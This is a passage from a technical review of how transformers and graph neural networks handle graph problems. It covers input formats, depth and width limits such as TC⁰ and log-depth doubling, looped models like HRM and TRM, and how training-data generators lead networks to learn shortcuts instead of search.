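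Rewriting can also help after training. Tahmasebi and Weber asked the language model Qwen2.5-7B to count edges in 24-node graphs, and for 94% of the graphs its answer changed across 16 rewritings. A majority vote over one answer to each of 16 rewritings was right 92% of the time, compared with 81% for a vote over 16 answers to the original prompt. Voting cannot remove a bias that appears in most rewritings. On eight-node graphs without cycles, the models they tested tended to report a cycle, and voting made them less accurate.

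A related method numbers the nodes at random each time the network runs. *Plain Transformers are Surprisingly Powerful Link Predictors* (2026) proves that, with this method, renumbering the input nodes does not change the distribution of answers. A single answer can still depend on which numbers were drawn.

### Matrix rows against edge lists

Yehudai and colleagues trained transformers on three sets of molecules, using matrix rows or edge lists as input. They also tried Laplacian eigenvectors, which describe each node by its place in the graph's overall shape. The table shows the area under the ROC curve, where guessing scores 50 and a perfect ranking scores 100.

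| Input | HIV inhibition | Entry into the brain | Binding to the enzyme BACE1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge list | 54.0 | 64.7 | 66.1 |
| Matrix rows | 61.9 | 67.6 | 68.6 |
| Laplacian eigenvectors | 68.1 | 55.3 | 63.6 |

Rows scored higher than the edge list on all three tasks, but only the difference on HIV is large compared with the variation between the three training runs. The edge list scored barely above guessing on HIV, which may be due more to that particular network than to the format. Guo and colleagues reached 87.4 on the same molecules with a transformer whose input was a walk along the bonds, though they used a different test split. Molecules are small and sparse, so these tasks do not test the main advantage of row tokens, which is that they keep the input short on dense graphs.

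### Graphs in language-model prompts

*Generalization Boundaries of Fine-Tuned Small Language Models for Graph Structural Inference* (Podstawski, 2026) compares adjacency lists with edge lists. Podstawski fine-tuned three language models of 3 to 4 billion parameters to estimate twelve properties, such as density and diameter, on graphs of 20 to 30 nodes, and measured how well their estimates ranked new graphs, where 1 is a perfect ranking. On graphs of the same size as in training, Qwen2.5-3B scored 0.987 with adjacency lists and 0.977 with edge lists. On graphs of 140 to 150 nodes, it scored 0.847 with adjacency lists and 0.596 with edge lists.

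Adjacency lists did better in 38 of the 39 combinations of model and graph size. One likely reason is that they keep each node's neighbours together, so the model does not have to search the whole list for them. *Graph Property Inference in Small Language Models* (2026) also found adjacency lists generally better, except with one model and prompting method.

The best format also depends on the task and on the model's training. Herbst and colleagues tested six models, including G1, a version of Qwen fine-tuned on edge lists, on 49 graph tasks. Switching to adjacency lists caused the largest drops on tasks that involve counting edges, which is easier when each edge appears once. Podstawski's prompts stated the number of edges, so his models did not have to count them. Full adjacency matrices often reduced accuracy considerably.

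G1 was the most sensitive to changes in format, although fine-tuning had improved its accuracy overall. Part of that improvement depended on how the nodes were numbered. In one task, the model had to pair nodes across two groups, with edges only between the groups. The first group always had the lowest numbers in the training data, and G1's accuracy fell when the researchers renumbered the nodes. The largest model, gpt-oss-120B, scored 88% in three of four text formats, so stronger models may be less affected by format.

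Unfamiliar node names cause similar problems. Porras-Valenzuela and colleagues found that G1's accuracy fell by 15 percentage points when they reordered the nodes and shuffled the edges, and much further when they replaced the node numbers with hexadecimal codes, which had not appeared in training. A transformer trained from scratch can fail completely on new names, because it stores a separate vector for each name and training adjusts only the vectors for names that appear. Drawing the names for small training graphs from a larger range avoids this. Longer sequences cause a similar difficulty, because they use input positions that were unused in training.

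### Graphs that fit but are still too hard

A graph that fits in memory may still be too hard for the network to learn from. Sanford and Fatemi trained a transformer with 60 million parameters to detect whether a given edge was in the input. Its accuracy was 67.6% with 1,000 training graphs and 96.1% with 100,000. The inputs were equally long in both cases, so memory did not limit accuracy. One layer can represent the lookup, but the network needed many examples to learn it.

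More data helps some designs more than others. On shortest paths, the same increase in data raised the transformer's accuracy from 57.4% to 97.1%, but raised the best graph neural network's accuracy only from 66.8% to 72.6%. Sanford and Fatemi suggest that the graph neural networks had reached the limit of what they could represent.

Porras-Valenzuela and colleagues found both kinds of limit in their tests. Models that read the graph as text became much less accurate as graphs grew, even when the prompt was only a few thousand tokens long. At 2,000 nodes they also ran out of room for their output. The researchers' system, GREG, passes the edges to a graph neural network and leaves only the node names in the prompt. This cuts the 2,000-node prompt from about 69,000 tokens to 11,000, and the number of attention scores by a factor of about 39. After training on graphs of up to 440 nodes, GREG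 remained accurate on many tasks at 2,000 nodes. But it was worse than the text model at counting edges exactly, which is easier when the prompt lists them.

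## How depth and width limit the problems a network can solve

A transformer with two layers carries out two rounds of attention on every graph, whether the graph has 20 nodes or 20,000. Each layer updates all the tokens at once, so a larger graph or a wider network adds work to each round but does not add rounds. However, a search that marks neighbours one edge at a time needs 500 rounds to reach a node 500 edges away. A network of fixed depth can solve connectivity on graphs of every size only if there is a method whose number of rounds does not grow with the graph, and complexity theorists doubt that such a method exists.

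### Fixed depth and the class TC⁰

A circuit is a set of logic gates connected without loops, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest route from input to output. A threshold gate outputs 1 if at least k of its inputs are 1 (or, in another version, at most k). With three inputs, k = 1 gives "or", k = 2 gives a majority vote and k = 3 gives "and". TC⁰ is the class of decision problems that threshold circuits can solve with constant depth and a number of gates that grows at most polynomially with input length.

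Merrill and Sabharwal proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) that threshold circuits of constant depth and polynomial size, the class TC⁰, can reproduce any transformer with a fixed number of layers if its internal numbers have on the order of log n bits for an input of n tokens. This precision is enough to store a token's position, but not to pack the whole input into one number. Attention fits into TC⁰ because it mostly adds up weighted values, and threshold circuits can add many numbers in constant depth. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the result to far higher precision than any practical network uses.

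Connectivity on undirected graphs is among the hardest problems in L, the class of problems solvable with memory proportional to log n. If connectivity were in TC⁰, all of L would be too. So if TC⁰ ≠ L, no transformer of this kind can decide connectivity on graphs of every size. Most theorists believe that TC⁰ ≠ L, but no one has proved it. Under the weaker assumption that TC⁰ ≠ P, these transformers also cannot solve every system of linear equations.

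The limit applies as inputs grow, so a large enough fixed network could still be right on every graph of 20 nodes. It also applies only when the network answers without writing out intermediate steps, because those steps add sequential computation.

### Doubling the reach

A network can determine whether two nodes are connected using fewer layers than there are edges on the path between them. Take a path of eight edges through nodes 1 to 9, and suppose that each node stores a list of nodes it can reach. In each round, every node adds to its own list the lists of all the nodes on it.

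| Round | Farthest node that node 1 can reach | How it follows |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | The edge 1–2 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 reaches 2, and 2 reaches 3 |
| 2 | 5 | 1 reaches 3, and 3 reaches 5 |
| 3 | 9 | 1 reaches 5, and 5 reaches 9 |

Each round doubles the known reach, from one edge to two, then four, then eight, so three rounds replace eight. A path of 1,000 edges would take ten rounds.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, built a transformer that finds which nodes of a graph are connected by repeatedly doubling the length of the paths it checks. After l rounds, it stores whether each node i can reach each node j in at most 2ˡ edges. Each round takes two layers. The first checks, for every midpoint k, whether i reaches k and k reaches j, and the second checks whether any midpoint worked. The whole network has 18 + 2⌈log₂ n⌉ layers for n nodes, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding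 up. With 32 layers, it handles any graph of up to 128 nodes, and with 80 layers, up to 2.1 billion.

Merrill and Sabharwal call the second limit, 2.1 billion nodes, practically unbounded, but the construction also needs n³ blank tokens as working space for a graph with n nodes. That is 2.1 million tokens for 128 nodes and about 10²⁸ for 2.1 billion, so memory limits the size of the graph long before depth does.

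*Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) gives a more efficient construction. The transformer takes an edge list as input, its depth grows with the logarithm of the largest component's diameter, and its width can grow as slowly as any fixed power of the input length. The construction comes from a model of parallel computing in which many machines each hold a small part of the input and exchange messages in rounds. One attention layer can deliver one round of messages. The machines can also simulate a transformer in a number of rounds proportional to its depth, so limits on the machines also apply to transformers.

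Researchers in parallel computing conjecture that telling one ring of n nodes from two rings of n/2 nodes takes on the order of log n rounds if each machine's memory grows more slowly than n. If they are right, narrow transformers need logarithmic depth to solve connectivity, and the doubling method is close to the best possible.

### Width in place of depth

The conjecture does not cover networks whose width grows as fast as the number of nodes, n. Yehudai and colleagues showed that two layers are then enough to tell whether a graph is one ring or two. Such a graph has only n edges, so attention can collect them all in a single token, and that token's small network then computes the answer. For connectivity in general graphs, which can have about n²/2 edges, they sketch a method that applies random compression to each row of the adjacency matrix. It needs only slightly more than linear width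 and succeeds with high probability.

The table gives the width that a constant-depth transformer needs for several tasks, ignoring constant factors, when each token is a row of the adjacency matrix.

| Task | Width |
|---|---|
| Finding each node's degree | log n is enough |
| Finding two nodes with directed edges both ways, with at most d edges per node | d log n is enough |
| The same task on any directed graph | n is enough, and nearly that much is necessary |
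| Telling one ring from two | n is enough, and nearly that much is necessary if the conjecture holds |
| Counting copies of a pattern with k nodes | n^(2−1/k) is enough |
| Checking whether given path fragments form one cycle through every edge | Nearly n² is necessary if the conjecture holds |

A width of about n² is enough for any graph problem, because one token can then hold the whole graph.

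The method for counting patterns divides the work among the tokens. To count triangles in a graph of 1,000 nodes, it splits the nodes into ten groups of 100. There are at most 1,000 ways to choose three groups, so each of the 1,000 tokens can check one choice, which covers at most 300 nodes.

For edges in both directions, the lower bound holds even at logarithmic depth and does not depend on any conjecture. If the width grew only like √n, which is too little to hold a whole row, the depth would have to grow almost as fast as the width. The bound applies only when the input is given as matrix rows.

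These constructions are consistent with the TC⁰ limit, which still holds if the width grows polynomially, because they assume a more powerful kind of transformer. Yehudai and colleagues, like Sanford and colleagues, assume that the small network that processes each token can compute any function of the token's vector, including the result of a long search. In an ordinary transformer, this network has only a couple of layers. The positive results may therefore overstate what real transformers can do. The lower bounds hold even under this unrealistic assumption, so they also apply to real transformers.

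Yehudai and colleagues also trained ordinary transformers with about 100,000 parameters each. The number of parameters in a layer grows with the square of its width, so ten layers of width 40 have about as many as one layer of width 125. The team tried five shapes between these extremes on graphs of 50 and 100 nodes, and averaged three runs for each shape. On the connectivity task, all the shapes reached similar accuracy, but the shallow, wide networks trained and ran much faster, probably because a graphics processor can compute all of a layer at once but has to compute the layers in order.

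The experiment supports choosing width for speed. It is weaker evidence that width can replace depth in a correct method, since a single ordinary layer is unlikely to search a 100-node graph exactly. All five network shapes may have learned the same shortcut, such as checking the adjacency matrix for a row of zeros, which indicates an isolated node. Near the density at which half of Erdős–Rényi graphs are connected, most of the disconnected ones contain an isolated node.

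### Limits of graph neural networks

In a graph neural network, information moves only one edge per layer, so the distance it travels cannot double with each layer. For example, no node's vector can distinguish one ring of 1,000 nodes from two rings of 500 until layer 250, because before then the part of the graph that can influence any one node is a simple chain in both cases. A transformer that doubles the distance each round could reach across the larger ring in nine rounds.

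If all the nodes start with the same vector, more layers may not help. The Weisfeiler–Leman test, published in 1968, shows when this happens. It gives every node the same colour, then repeatedly recolours each node according to its own colour and its neighbours' colours. On the six-node graph with edges 1–2, 2–3, 3–5 and 4–6, the first round separates nodes 2 and 3, which have two neighbours, from the others, which have one. The second round separates nodes 1 and 5, whose neighbour has two neighbours, from nodes 4 and 6, whose neighbour has one. Further rounds don't separate any more nodes.

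In both the ring of six nodes and the two triangles from the previous section, all nodes keep the same colour, so the test cannot distinguish the connected graph from the disconnected one. Two research groups proved in 2018 that message-passing networks with identical starting vectors cannot distinguish any two graphs that the test cannot. Random starting vectors are one remedy. Another is to store values for every group of k nodes, but Yehudai and colleagues point out that this takes on the order of nᵏ values, which is 27 million for groups of three in a 300-node graph.

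A further problem is that the number of nodes within reach can grow exponentially with depth, while the width stays the same. Uri Alon and Eran Yahav drew attention to this bottleneck in 2020. If every node has three neighbours and the graph has no cycles, each node has 3,070 nodes within ten edges, including itself. A vector of 64 numbers with 16 bits each holds 1,024 bits, which is too few to store one bit from each of those nodes.

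Bottlenecks also occur where few edges connect large parts of a graph. Suppose a single edge joins two halves, and the answer depends on comparing 10,000 bits from one half with 10,000 from the other. At width 64, each layer can send 1,024 bits across the edge, so the network needs ten layers, or five at width 128. In 2019, Andreas Loukas proved general limits of this kind using results about computers that exchange short messages with their neighbours. For several graph problems, the product of depth and width must exceed some power of the number of nodes, even if every node has an identifier and each layer can compute any function of the messages it receives.

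### Reusing the same layers

A network can gain depth without gaining parameters by running the same layers repeatedly. Merrill and Sabharwal's connectivity network uses the same pair of layers for every doubling, so a larger graph needs more repetitions but no new parameters.

*Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to puzzles. Its network, HRM, has 27 million parameters in two four-layer modules, each with its own state. The fast module updates its state twice, the slow module updates once, and the cycle then repeats once. An outer loop runs this procedure up to 16 times, starting each time from the states the previous run produced, so a puzzle passes through the equivalent of up to 384 layers. During training, the network predicts the full solution and receives a correction after every pass of the outer loop, a method known as deep supervision.

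The training set for Sudoku had only 1,000 puzzles, although Wang and colleagues made 1,000 versions of each by permuting digits, rows and columns. The puzzles are hard enough that a good solver program guesses and backtracks 22 times on average, compared with 0.45 times for a recent set of handmade puzzles. HRM solved 55.0% of about 423,000 test puzzles. It also found the shortest path in 74.5% of new mazes after training on 1,000 mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. An eight-layer transformer of the same size solved almost none of the puzzles or mazes.

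Wang and colleagues also report nearly perfect Sudoku accuracy, but for a network trained on 3.8 million puzzles. With that much data, the ordinary transformer reached 16.9%. They attribute its poor results to its fixed depth. Making the transformer deeper improved its accuracy on the large training set, but making it wider did not. This is more direct evidence than the TC⁰ limit they also cite, which concerns growing inputs and so cannot explain a failure on 9 × 9 grids.

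In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) simplified the design to a single two-layer network, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM). The network updates a working state six times, then the current answer once, and runs this cycle three times per pass of the outer loop. One version of TRM replaces attention with a fixed-size layer that mixes all the cells. It solved 87.4% of the Sudoku puzzles with 5 million parameters, but none of the mazes. The version with attention, which has 7 million parameters, solved 74.7% of the Sudoku puzzles and 85.3% of the mazes.

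### Which component mattered

Wang and colleagues modelled HRM's two speeds on the brain, but later tests showed that most of its performance came from other parts. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* tested the network on a benchmark whose puzzles each require inferring a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. The hierarchy made little difference compared with a transformer of similar size. According to figures Jolicoeur-Martineau cites, the hierarchy raised accuracy from 35.7% to 39.0%, while deep supervision raised it from 19% to 39%.

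Jolicoeur-Martineau's own tests on Sudoku were less favourable to a completely flat design. Merging TRM's working state and answer into one state reduced accuracy from 87.4% to 71.9%. Using four layers instead of two, with fewer repetitions to keep the total depth similar, reduced it to 79.5%. She attributes this to overfitting on 1,000 puzzles, although she has no theory to explain it. With more repetitions, accuracy was highest at 42 layers per pass and fell to 84.2% at 72.

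*Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (Glass, Zhang and Swoboda, 2026) reports good results with a single state. Some parts of the state copy the network's latest output, while others average over many earlier outputs, and the network reads its answer only from the slowly changing parts. This model, STRM, solved 92.1% of the Sudoku puzzles at its best point in training, compared with 88.3% for a retrained TRM. By the end of training, STRM had fallen to 91.2% and TRM to 77.3%. Each figure is an average of only two runs, but the final gap is large. A hierarchy of modules therefore seems unnecessary, though a slowly changing record of earlier outputs is useful.

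Glass and colleagues also found an error in the labels of TRM's maze data. A maze can have several shortest paths, and the label is the one the original search program chose by a fixed tie-breaking rule. TRM's code rotated and reflected each maze together with its path, and the transformed path could break the rule. In their tests, TRM solved 84.6% of mazes without the rotated and reflected copies and 11.7% with them. Once they recomputed the paths, it reached 94.5%, about the same as STRM. *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* (2026) avoids the ambiguity by adding a set of mazes with only one solution.

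Other networks from 2026 score higher on Sudoku, but many used more data or computation. One reached 98.75% by running many randomly varied attempts and choosing among them. Another reportedly scored 97.5% after training on all 3.8 million puzzles, but scored only about 20% when Glass and colleagues retrained it on the usual 1,000. *Thinking with Looped Flows* (2026) reports better results than TRM on Sudoku, mazes and both versions of the grid benchmark with a single attempt per puzzle.

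The extra depth contributes to these scores. STRM was trained with 16 passes of the outer loop. With puzzle size fixed, its Sudoku accuracy was 85.1% with eight passes, 91.2% with 16 and 96.7% with 64. But a looped network can also settle on a wrong answer. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) documents this in HRM, on both Sudoku and mazes. When HRM solved a maze, it nearly always did so in the first few passes. A search advancing one cell per layer would need about five passes for a path of 110 cells, so HRM may be moving information across the maze faster than one cell per layer.

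### Weights that exist and weights that training finds

Training may not find parameters that solve a problem even when a proof shows that they exist, but in some experiments the results of training closely match the theory. Merrill and Sabharwal trained transformers to track a sequence of rearrangements of five objects and report the combined rearrangement after each one. Like connectivity, this task is beyond fixed-depth transformers under standard conjectures, but depth proportional to log n is enough for it. They measured the longest sequence each network could track with at least 95% accuracy. Doubling that length took about five more layers, while doubling the width added only about seven rearrangements. By their fitted formulas, 24 layers of width 512 can track about 310 rearrangements, while six layers of width 1,024 can track about 30. These figures come from the best run for each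 combination of depth and width, so typical runs may do worse.

Sanford and colleagues also found that experiments matched their theory on a task that requires following a chain of k references through a sequence. The depth that trained networks needed grew with log k, as the theory predicts, and the networks' internal workings resembled the theoretical construction.

Training can fail to find a solution that a network's depth and width allow, as results on Sudoku show. To save memory, HRM's training method backpropagates through only the last two module updates. When Jolicoeur-Martineau trained TRM with a similar approximation, it solved 56.5% of the test puzzles. When she backpropagated through a full cycle of seven updates, it solved 87.4%. Both versions had the same layers, number of parameters and computation per puzzle, so they could represent the same solutions. Similarly, without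 averaging, STRM solved 99.3% of its training puzzles but only 55.0% of new ones.

In theory, very few layers are enough for a correct method of deciding connectivity, but the transformers of Ye and colleagues learned the degree shortcut instead. The shortcut worked on almost all of the training graphs, so training did little to push the models toward using extra depth for a search.

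## Which training graphs teach a search method and which teach shortcuts

A network can learn the wrong rule even when the generator covers every instance of a problem, because training rewards any rule that works on the instances that appear often. Zhang and colleagues showed this with logic problems. Each problem has a list of facts, a list of rules such as "if A and B, then C", and a statement that may or may not follow from them. The problems contain up to 30 statements and 120 rules, and take at most six steps of reasoning. The researchers first set BERT's parameters by hand so that it solved all of the problems.

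They then trained BERT on problems from two generators. The rules-first generator draws facts and rules at random, then computes which statements follow. The answers-first generator first labels each statement true or false, then draws facts and rules consistent with those labels. Both generators can produce every problem in the set. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on problems that take two, four and six steps.

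| Training problems | Test problems | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules first | Rules first | 99.7 | 98.3 | 95.5 |
| Rules first | Answers first | 99.3 | 90.4 | 57.3 |
| Answers first | Answers first | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Answers first | Rules first | 53.0 | 59.5 | 69.2 |

Training on both kinds of problem gave good results on both, but accuracy on six-step problems fell to 55.2% when the researchers slightly changed the answers-first generator.

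BERT used the number of rules as one of its cues. Adding a rule can never make a provable statement unprovable, so problems with many rules tend to have the answer "yes" under almost any generator. In the rules-first data, the answer was "yes" for 92.7% of the problems with 80 rules. To remove this cue, Zhang and colleagues generated ten times as many problems as they needed and kept a subset in which "yes" and "no" were equally common for each number of rules up to 80. BERT's accuracy on six-step answers-first problems rose from 57.3% to 68.1%.

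The number of problems needed grows quickly as more cues are removed at once. Among rules-first problems with 15 facts, 58 rules and a certain average rule length, 99.1% have the answer "yes". Balancing that group alone would require at least 55 times as many problems.

### Clique and chromatic numbers

A high score is also hard to interpret when simple statistics nearly determine the answer. In *Deep Learning Chromatic and Clique Numbers of Graphs*, Van Hulse and Friedman (2021) trained networks to predict a graph's clique number and chromatic number from its adjacency matrix. The clique number is the size of the largest set of nodes that are all connected to each other, and the chromatic number is the fewest colours needed to give neighbouring nodes different colours. Both are NP-hard to compute, and the researchers used exact solvers to label about 250,000 training graphs of up to 50 nodes.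 On new graphs, their final network's predictions were within 1 of the true chromatic number 90.9% of the time and within 1 of the true clique number 88.0% of the time.

The baseline, a straight line fitted to the number of edges, came within one of the correct answer only 42.3% and 40.1% of the time. But the number of edges is a poor measure of density in this data, because the generator draws a graph with between 2 and 50 nodes, then adds isolated nodes until there are 50. A graph with 300 edges could be a complete graph on 25 nodes, with a clique number of 25, or a sparse graph on all 50, whose largest clique usually has four or five nodes. A network can tell these apart by counting the empty rows in the matrix.

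In a random graph, the number of non-isolated nodes and the density among them largely determine the clique number and the chromatic number. A random 50-node graph with half of the possible edges contains on average about 48 cliques of seven nodes, two of eight nodes and 0.04 of nine nodes. Its clique number is nearly always seven or eight, so a guess of eight would almost always be within one. The chromatic number also varies little among random graphs of the same size and density.

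A formula with these two inputs might therefore do as well as the network, but Van Hulse and Friedman did not test one. Their best networks were convolutional networks, which were designed for images and look for patterns among neighbouring matrix entries. The generator numbers the nodes at random, so neighbouring entries have no special relationship, but a convolutional network can still estimate density from them. A better test would use graphs with the same numbers of nodes and edges but different clique numbers. For example, the generator could hide a 15-node clique in a random graph and delete as many edges elsewhere as the clique added.

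### Three generators for a search task

Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, designed a generator to make such cues useless. Each instance consists of a directed acyclic graph, in which edges are one-way and following them never leads back to the same node, along with a start node and a goal node. The network has to output the next node on a path from start to goal.

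The difficulty depends on the lookahead, which the researchers define as the length of the path to the goal or of the longest wrong branch, whichever is shorter. Suppose the edges are 1→2, 2→4, 1→3 and 3→5, the start is node 1 and the goal is node 5. Looking one step ahead finds only nodes 2 and 3, neither of which is the goal, so the search has to look two steps ahead. If the wrong branch had ended at node 2, one step would have been enough, because ruling out node 2 leaves only node 3.

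They trained six-layer transformers on inputs of 128 tokens, enough for graphs of up to 41 nodes. Each network saw 883 million examples from one of three generators:

- The naive generator puts the nodes in a line and gives each one between one and four incoming edges from earlier nodes. It then picks the start and goal at random. The lookahead is usually one or two, and almost never more than six.
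- The star generator puts the start at the centre of several chains of equal length, with the goal at the end of one of them. The number and length of the chains vary.
- The balanced generator chooses the lookahead first, with every value up to 20 equally likely. It builds a chain of that length from the start to the goal, and adds wrong branches that are at least as long.

On its own, this last procedure would leave cues, because the start would be the only node without an incoming edge and every other node would have exactly one. The balanced generator therefore adds a chain leading into the start, then adds extra nodes with random connections.

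The network trained on balanced graphs was nearly perfect on all three kinds of graph. The one trained on stars did reasonably well on balanced graphs but less well on naive ones. The one trained on naive graphs did poorly on longer lookaheads, including lookaheads of five, which its training set contained.

Graph search is in P, so labels can be computed efficiently and a fast generator does not have to leave out any instances. The naive generator can produce every directed acyclic graph with at most four incoming edges per node, but it produces graphs that require long searches too rarely for the network to learn from them.

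Even with balanced training, the network learned to search only slightly further than its examples required. When the researchers limited the lookahead to 12 in training, the network also handled lookaheads of 13 and 14, but none longer.

### The method inside the trained network

To find out how the network solved the task, Saparov and colleagues changed its attention weights one at a time and noted which changes affected the answer. They then altered parts of the input to see what information each important attention step used. They did this for 2,000 graphs and used the results to reconstruct the network's calculation on each one.

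In almost every case, the network trained on balanced graphs used a method called path merging. Each node's vector records a set of nodes that the node can reach. In each layer, a node copies the set of a node at the edge of its own set and merges it into its own, as in the doubling method from the previous section. The same analysis did not find path merging in an untrained network.

In principle, six layers of doubling can cover 64 edges, but the trained network often merged smaller sets than it could have. The longest lookahead in training was only 20, so training did not require it to double its reach in every layer. This probably also explains why the network trained on lookaheads up to 12 failed beyond 14. The analysis does not rule out that the networks also used other rules on some graphs.

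### Larger graphs and larger networks

Training became less reliable as the graphs grew. Saparov and colleagues trained eight-layer networks from 14 random starting points for each maximum graph size, with 236 million examples per run. The share of runs that reached 99.5% accuracy on the training task fell almost to zero on the largest graphs. Too few layers are unlikely to be the reason, because eight layers can cover 256 edges if each layer doubles the distance searched.

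In a separate test on graphs of up to 31 nodes, the researchers varied the number of parameters. Larger networks reached an early plateau faster, where their predictions were partly correct, but the number of examples they needed to get past it was not clearly related to their size. The researchers used only four starting points per network size, and results varied widely between runs, so the test could have missed a moderate benefit from size.

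These experiments do not establish why larger graphs are harder to learn. The training budget may have been too small. Larger graphs allow longer lookaheads and many more arrangements of wrong branches, so a fixed number of examples includes fewer of each kind. Perhaps extra parameters did not help because the smaller networks already had enough to represent path merging, and the difficulty was in finding the right values for them.

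Saparov and colleagues conclude that making transformers larger will not lead to robust search. This goes further than their evidence, which comes from small networks trained from scratch on a single task. They acknowledge that much larger networks might behave differently.

They also divided the search into smaller steps. In one version, the network receives the graph and the nodes that a depth-first search has visited so far, and predicts the next one. Depth-first search follows one branch to its end, then backs up and tries another. Three layers were enough to learn this on every graph size tested, but larger graphs required more training. Larger networks needed fewer examples but more total computation, because each example took more computation to process.

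In the other version, the network alternates between choosing a visited node that still has an unvisited neighbour and naming that neighbour. A four-layer network again had more difficulty as graphs grew, and making the network larger did not help. In both versions, every training example gave the network a correct history and one next step to predict, so the difficulty with larger graphs did not come from the network's own earlier mistakes.

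### What graphs beyond a network's reach teach it

Ye and colleagues give a more precise explanation for one kind of failure. In their simplified transformer, each layer computes

(1/n) · ReLU(hWhᵀ) · h,

where h contains the current values for all n nodes, W contains the layer's weights, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Because h appears three times, a layer that starts with Aᵐ can produce A³ᵐ. Starting from the adjacency matrix A, the network can therefore compute A³ after one layer and A⁹ after two, which is why L layers are enough for graphs of diameter up to 3ᴸ.

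The researchers also proved that L layers cannot do better if the weights are never negative, because any such network makes a mistake on some graph of diameter 3ᴸ + 1. If the network ever links two nodes in different components, a graph can combine the part that causes this error with a separate chain long enough to give the required diameter. If it never does, information travels at most three times as far with each layer, so the network misses the connection between two nodes that are 3ᴸ + 1 edges apart. For two layers, the proof requires at least 23 nodes.

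In practice, the limit was close to the theoretical value. Two-layer networks were at least 99% accurate on pairs of nodes up to nine edges apart, but not on more distant pairs. The limit for three-layer networks was 27 edges. An ordinary two-layer transformer also had a limit of nine edges.

The numbering of the nodes does not affect connectivity, so a good network should treat all nodes alike. Ye and colleagues showed that the weights of such a network split into two parts, one built from the identity matrix I and the other from J, the matrix whose entries are all 1. In the first layer, the I part uses the product AIA, which equals A². The J part uses AJA, in which the entry for two nodes is the product of their degrees.

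In the six-node graph with edges 1–2, 2–3, 3–5 and 4–6, nodes 1, 4 and 5 all have degree 2, counting the 1s on the diagonal of A. The degree-counting part therefore gives a score of 4 to both the connected pair 1 and 5 and the unconnected pair 1 and 4. The path-following part completes the layer by multiplying A² by A, and the entry in A³ is positive only for the connected pair.

Both parts grow at first because both help on easy pairs. The mix of training graphs then determines which part dominates. The degree-counting part wrongly gives positive scores to pairs of nodes in different components, so training on such pairs weakens it. But the path-following part cannot recognise connections longer than 3ᴸ edges, so if the training set contains them, training can reduce the error on them only by strengthening the degree-counting part.

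This suggests a simple remedy for the ordinary two-layer transformers, which had failed on two separate ten-node chains after training on a billion random graphs. Ye and colleagues repeated the training without graphs of diameter above nine, and the network then generalised to the two chains. It also did better on graphs made of two separate ten-node cliques.

Fewer than a fifth of ER(20, 0.08) graphs have a diameter above nine, which follows from a bound on the expected number of node pairs exactly ten edges apart. So a minority of the training set was enough to cause the failure. A very small share may be harmless, since a smaller network still predicted perfectly on separate chains when its training set included a few graphs beyond its limit.

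A one-layer network can handle a diameter of three, and it performed best overall when trained on graphs with diameters up to three. Trained only on easier graphs, with diameters up to two, it solved short test chains but not longer ones. With diameters up to four, it struggled on both.

### Assumptions behind the proof

The theorem about training depends on several conditions that ordinary transformers do not meet:

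- The network has no softmax, the usual step that makes each token's attention weights sum to one, and no separate processing of each token between attention steps.
- Its weights are never negative and treat all nodes alike. In the experiments, the researchers did not impose either condition, but the trained weights came close to the predicted form.
- Training minimises a modified error function, and the proof shows only that it approaches points where small changes to the weights bring no further improvement.
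- The penalty for linking separate components outweighs the reward for recognising true connections. The theorem assumes this about the balance between the two forces, and does not derive it for a particular generator.

The clearest result about graphs beyond the limit applies only to connected graphs. The ER(20, 0.08) graphs have about four isolated nodes on average, so hardly any of them are connected. The experiment with filtered training graphs is therefore stronger evidence about ordinary transformers than the proof is.

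### Connectivity within one graph

*Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (Roy and Saparov, 2025) studies a different task, in which a network learns about a single fixed graph. Its input is only two node names, not the graph itself, and it predicts whether a directed path leads from one node to the other. It trains on most of the pairs in the graph and has to infer the answers for the rest.

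Four-layer transformers were almost perfectly accurate on a 100-node grid whose edges all pointed right or up. On ten separate chains of ten nodes, accuracy was about 80%, and making the network wider did not improve it. Lengthening the ten chains raised accuracy from about 60% with 50 nodes in total to nearly 100% with 200 or more.

The researchers attribute this to how easily a network can assign coordinates to the nodes. On a grid, a path leads from one node to another exactly when neither coordinate decreases. They argue that separate chains have no such simple arrangement, but two coordinates are enough for chains too. One chain can occupy the points (0, 10), (1, 11) and so on up to (9, 19), and another (10, 0), (11, 1) and so on up to (19, 9). Moving between the chains always increases one coordinate and decreases the other, so the grid rule correctly gives no path between them. More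 chains can be added in the same way.

The number of positive examples, meaning ordered pairs of nodes joined by a path, is a more likely explanation. A 10 × 10 grid has 2,925 such pairs, while ten chains of ten nodes have only 450. Longer chains contain more of them, which fits the improvement on larger graphs. Grids with more dimensions but the same number of nodes have fewer, and the networks also did worse on those grids.

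### The path-star dispute

In 2024, Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan described a seemingly trivial search task that language models failed to learn. The graph is a star with several arms of equal length. The model receives the edges in random order, along with the central node and the node at the end of one arm, and has to list the nodes on that arm in order, starting from the centre. Models did no better than picking an arm at random. Bachmann and Nagarajan argued that this failure revealed a flaw in next-token prediction, the standard way to train language models.

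During training, the model predicts each node of the answer from the correct nodes before it. Once it has seen the first node of the correct arm, it can find each later node by looking up one edge. Only choosing that first node requires a search, so only one token in each answer trains the model to search.

Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, confirmed that the failure occurs even on a star with two arms and nine nodes. But several small changes made the task learnable, including:

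- hiding some of the earlier nodes in the answer during training;
- training the model to predict all the remaining nodes of the arm at each step;
- choosing the target from anywhere along the arm instead of always using its end;
- mixing arms of different lengths;
- training on arms with side branches, then testing on plain stars.

Frydenlund argues that all these changes give the model shorter versions of the same search to learn from. A target two edges from the centre is easy to find, and the same procedure with more steps finds a target four edges away. In the original task, every search has the same length, so the model gets no easier examples.

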